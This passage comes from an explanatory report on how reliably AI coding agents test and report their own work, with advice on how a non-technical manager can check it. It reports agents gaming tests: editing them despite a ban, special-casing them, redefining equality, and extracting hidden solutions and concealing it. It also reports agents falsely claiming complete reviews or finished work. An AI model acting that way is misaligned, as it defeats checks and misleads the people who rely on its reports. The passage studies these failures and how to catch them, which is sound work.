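Nearly all the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed relied on agent-written tests. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured how strong such tests are when agents write a full set from a detailed specification, with no code to copy. They took 165 open-source programs and made an average of 74 faulty versions of each, with each version breaking one requirement.

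| Model | Tests that accepted the correct program | Faulty versions caught | Reference tests passed by the model's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 56% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 50% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 38% | 87% |

The models could build most of what the specifications required. The tests they wrote were rarely wrong but left out many cases. For example, one program had to accept several files at once, and a faulty version ignored every file after the first. Claude Opus 5's test used two files and caught the fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol's used one and missed it.

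This suggests that the *q* of 5% in the calculation may be optimistic. If a checker missed 44% of misreadings, 4.4% of all requests would end in an undetected misreading, even if the checker shared none of the misreadings. The real figure may be lower, because a misreading of the whole request should be easier to catch than one broken detail.

Writing down what code should do before testing it seems to help. *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (Tufano, McClure and colleagues, 2026), a study at Google, compared two agents that used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. One wrote tests directly. The other first described, in ordinary language, what had to be true before each part of the program ran (preconditions) and what that part guaranteed afterwards (postconditions). Both saw the corrected code for 90 past bugs at Google but weren't told what the bugs were. An agent was counted as catching a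 bug if its tests passed on the corrected code and at least one failed on the old code.

| Attempts per bug | Tests written directly | Conditions written first | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.9% | 41.1% | +4.2 points | 0.31 |
| 5 | 53.4% | 63.2% | +9.8 points | 0.035 |

The gain is statistically significant over five attempts but not over one. Writing the conditions used 38% more tokens, enough for about two more attempts by the other agent. That agent's fifth attempt added only 1.6 points, so the extra tokens probably don't explain the whole gain.

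The tests caught the bug in 55% of attempts when the written conditions included the rule that the bug broke, and in 19% when they didn't. Some of that difference may arise because obvious bugs are easier both to describe and to catch.

In the study, another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also compared the agent's tests with the developers' own for readability, coverage of unusual cases and good practice. It rated the agent's tests better in 56.7% of cases, which is weak evidence that the agent would catch more bugs than a developer.

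The agent also worked out its conditions from code that people had already corrected. New code may be wrong, and the agent could write down the mistake as a guarantee. The method allows a developer to correct the conditions before the agent writes any tests, but Tufano and colleagues skipped that step, so their study didn't measure how much it would help.

### When the tests contradict the request

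Suppose the manager notices the problem with Maria and adds a line to the specification: "Send each customer one catalogue, at their newest address." Line 8 now contradicts it, because Mill Lane has to stay on the list. The agent should tell the manager about the contradiction. But it could instead quietly edit the test for line 8, or add a special case that satisfies the test and sends Maria a second catalogue.

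In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created conflicts like this by altering the tests in existing benchmarks. They told agents to follow the written description and stop if the tests were flawed, so an agent could pass only by breaking the instructions. On larger software tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming exercises with one wrong expected result, it passed 2.9% of the time.

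Some agents edited the tests despite an explicit ban. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected result, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. The researchers tried several remedies.

- Strict instructions to stop and explain a flawed test cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on short exercises, but only from 66% to 54% on the larger tasks.
- Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the agents then did worse on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss but left the other tricks available.
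- Letting the agent stop and flag the task for a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and that of o3, an older OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. It made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

Newer models have improved unevenly. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20% when instructed not to cheat. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% without that instruction and 37.5% with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. But on unfamiliar tasks that involved operating a computer, it took improper shortcuts about 15% of the time.

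By contrast, METR (2026) detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal it. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating. These evaluations used different tasks, so their rates don't form a single trend.

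### Claims that the work is finished

Most people learn what an agent did from its final report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the record of what each agent had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported.

In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, 69% overstated success. One agent said it had fixed a database's missing tables. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code had skipped every instruction for creating a table. Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time.

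Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested the simpler claim that an agent had looked at every file it was asked to review. Twelve models carried out 1,140 reviews of code or documents. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else. In 68% of the reviews, the agent missed at least one file completely.

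| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Share |
|---|---|
| It had covered everything | 53% |
| Nothing about the gap | 27% |
| It had not covered everything | 20% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file. Those that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew that more review was needed. Smyth and colleagues made the five scenarios hard to review thoroughly, after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably, so the rates are probably higher than they would be for small jobs.

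An admission of failure seems more trustworthy than a claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build or improve other agents, found that the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run.

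Companies see the same problem in their own work. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 includes a case in which the model claimed to have tested work from end to end when it hadn't. In Anthropic's September tests, Mythos 5.1 made false claims of completion less often than earlier Claude models.

### What the manager can do in half an hour

The manager can't read the program and doesn't have time to check thousands of customers. She would do best to spend her first few minutes, before the agent starts, writing acceptance criteria about people she knows: "Maria Keller gets one catalogue, at Station Road. Tom Keller still gets the newsletter."

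The experiments by Kaufman and Murali and by Fakhoury and colleagues suggest that concrete examples like these are easier to judge than general rules, and examples also helped the agent in ICAE-Bench. But none of these experiments had clients write criteria for their own projects, so the benefit to the manager is an inference.

She should keep the criteria where the agent can't edit them. She could also hide a few from the agent, since it can't write special cases for tests it hasn't seen. *ImpossibleBench* supports hiding tests, but it also found that hiding them lowered performance on ordinary tasks, and it didn't test showing some and hiding the rest.

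Once the list is ready, she should look up customers the agent didn't choose. Random checks can easily miss rare mistakes. If the program mishandles 2% of households, a random sample of 20 has only about a 33% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98²⁰). She would do better to pick customers the program is likely to mishandle, such as someone who has moved, a couple who order separately and a customer in the block of forty flats.

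The missing cases in TestSuiteBench support this advice, but good test cases aren't always enough. When *SpecGuardBench* replaced the agents' test cases with ones known to expose the violation, GPT-5.6 Sol's checks caught about two thirds of the violations they had missed, but Claude Opus 5's caught only about a quarter. A good case is little use if the checker expects the wrong answer, so the manager has to decide for herself how many catalogues the Kellers should get, preferably before she sees the agent's answer. None of these studies measured how many mistakes a client finds this way.

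She can also give another model her original request, her answers to the agent's questions and the finished list, but not the specification or the code. The experiments on tests written after faulty code favour this arrangement, but they concern mistakes in code and didn't test whether a fresh model would notice that a specification was based on a misreading of the client's request. A second model may also misread the request in the same way, as all six models did when Councilman and colleagues asked them to copy a file.

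Asking the agent what it left undone is quick, but the manager shouldn't rely on the answer. Smyth and colleagues had told agents to report how they scoped their reviews, and most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. It is better to ask for something she can inspect, such as the list of customers who will no longer get a catalogue. A separate model can also compare the agent's report with its record of actions. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this, and it scored 93 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to accurate and inaccurate reports. It checks whether the agent did what it claimed, which may still not be what she wanted.

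Other people are responsible for some of the checking. The accounts department can confirm that its order histories are intact, and whoever sends the newsletter can produce the next issue's list from the changed table and compare it with the previous list. They would see that Tom's name was missing and could restore it before he missed an issue.
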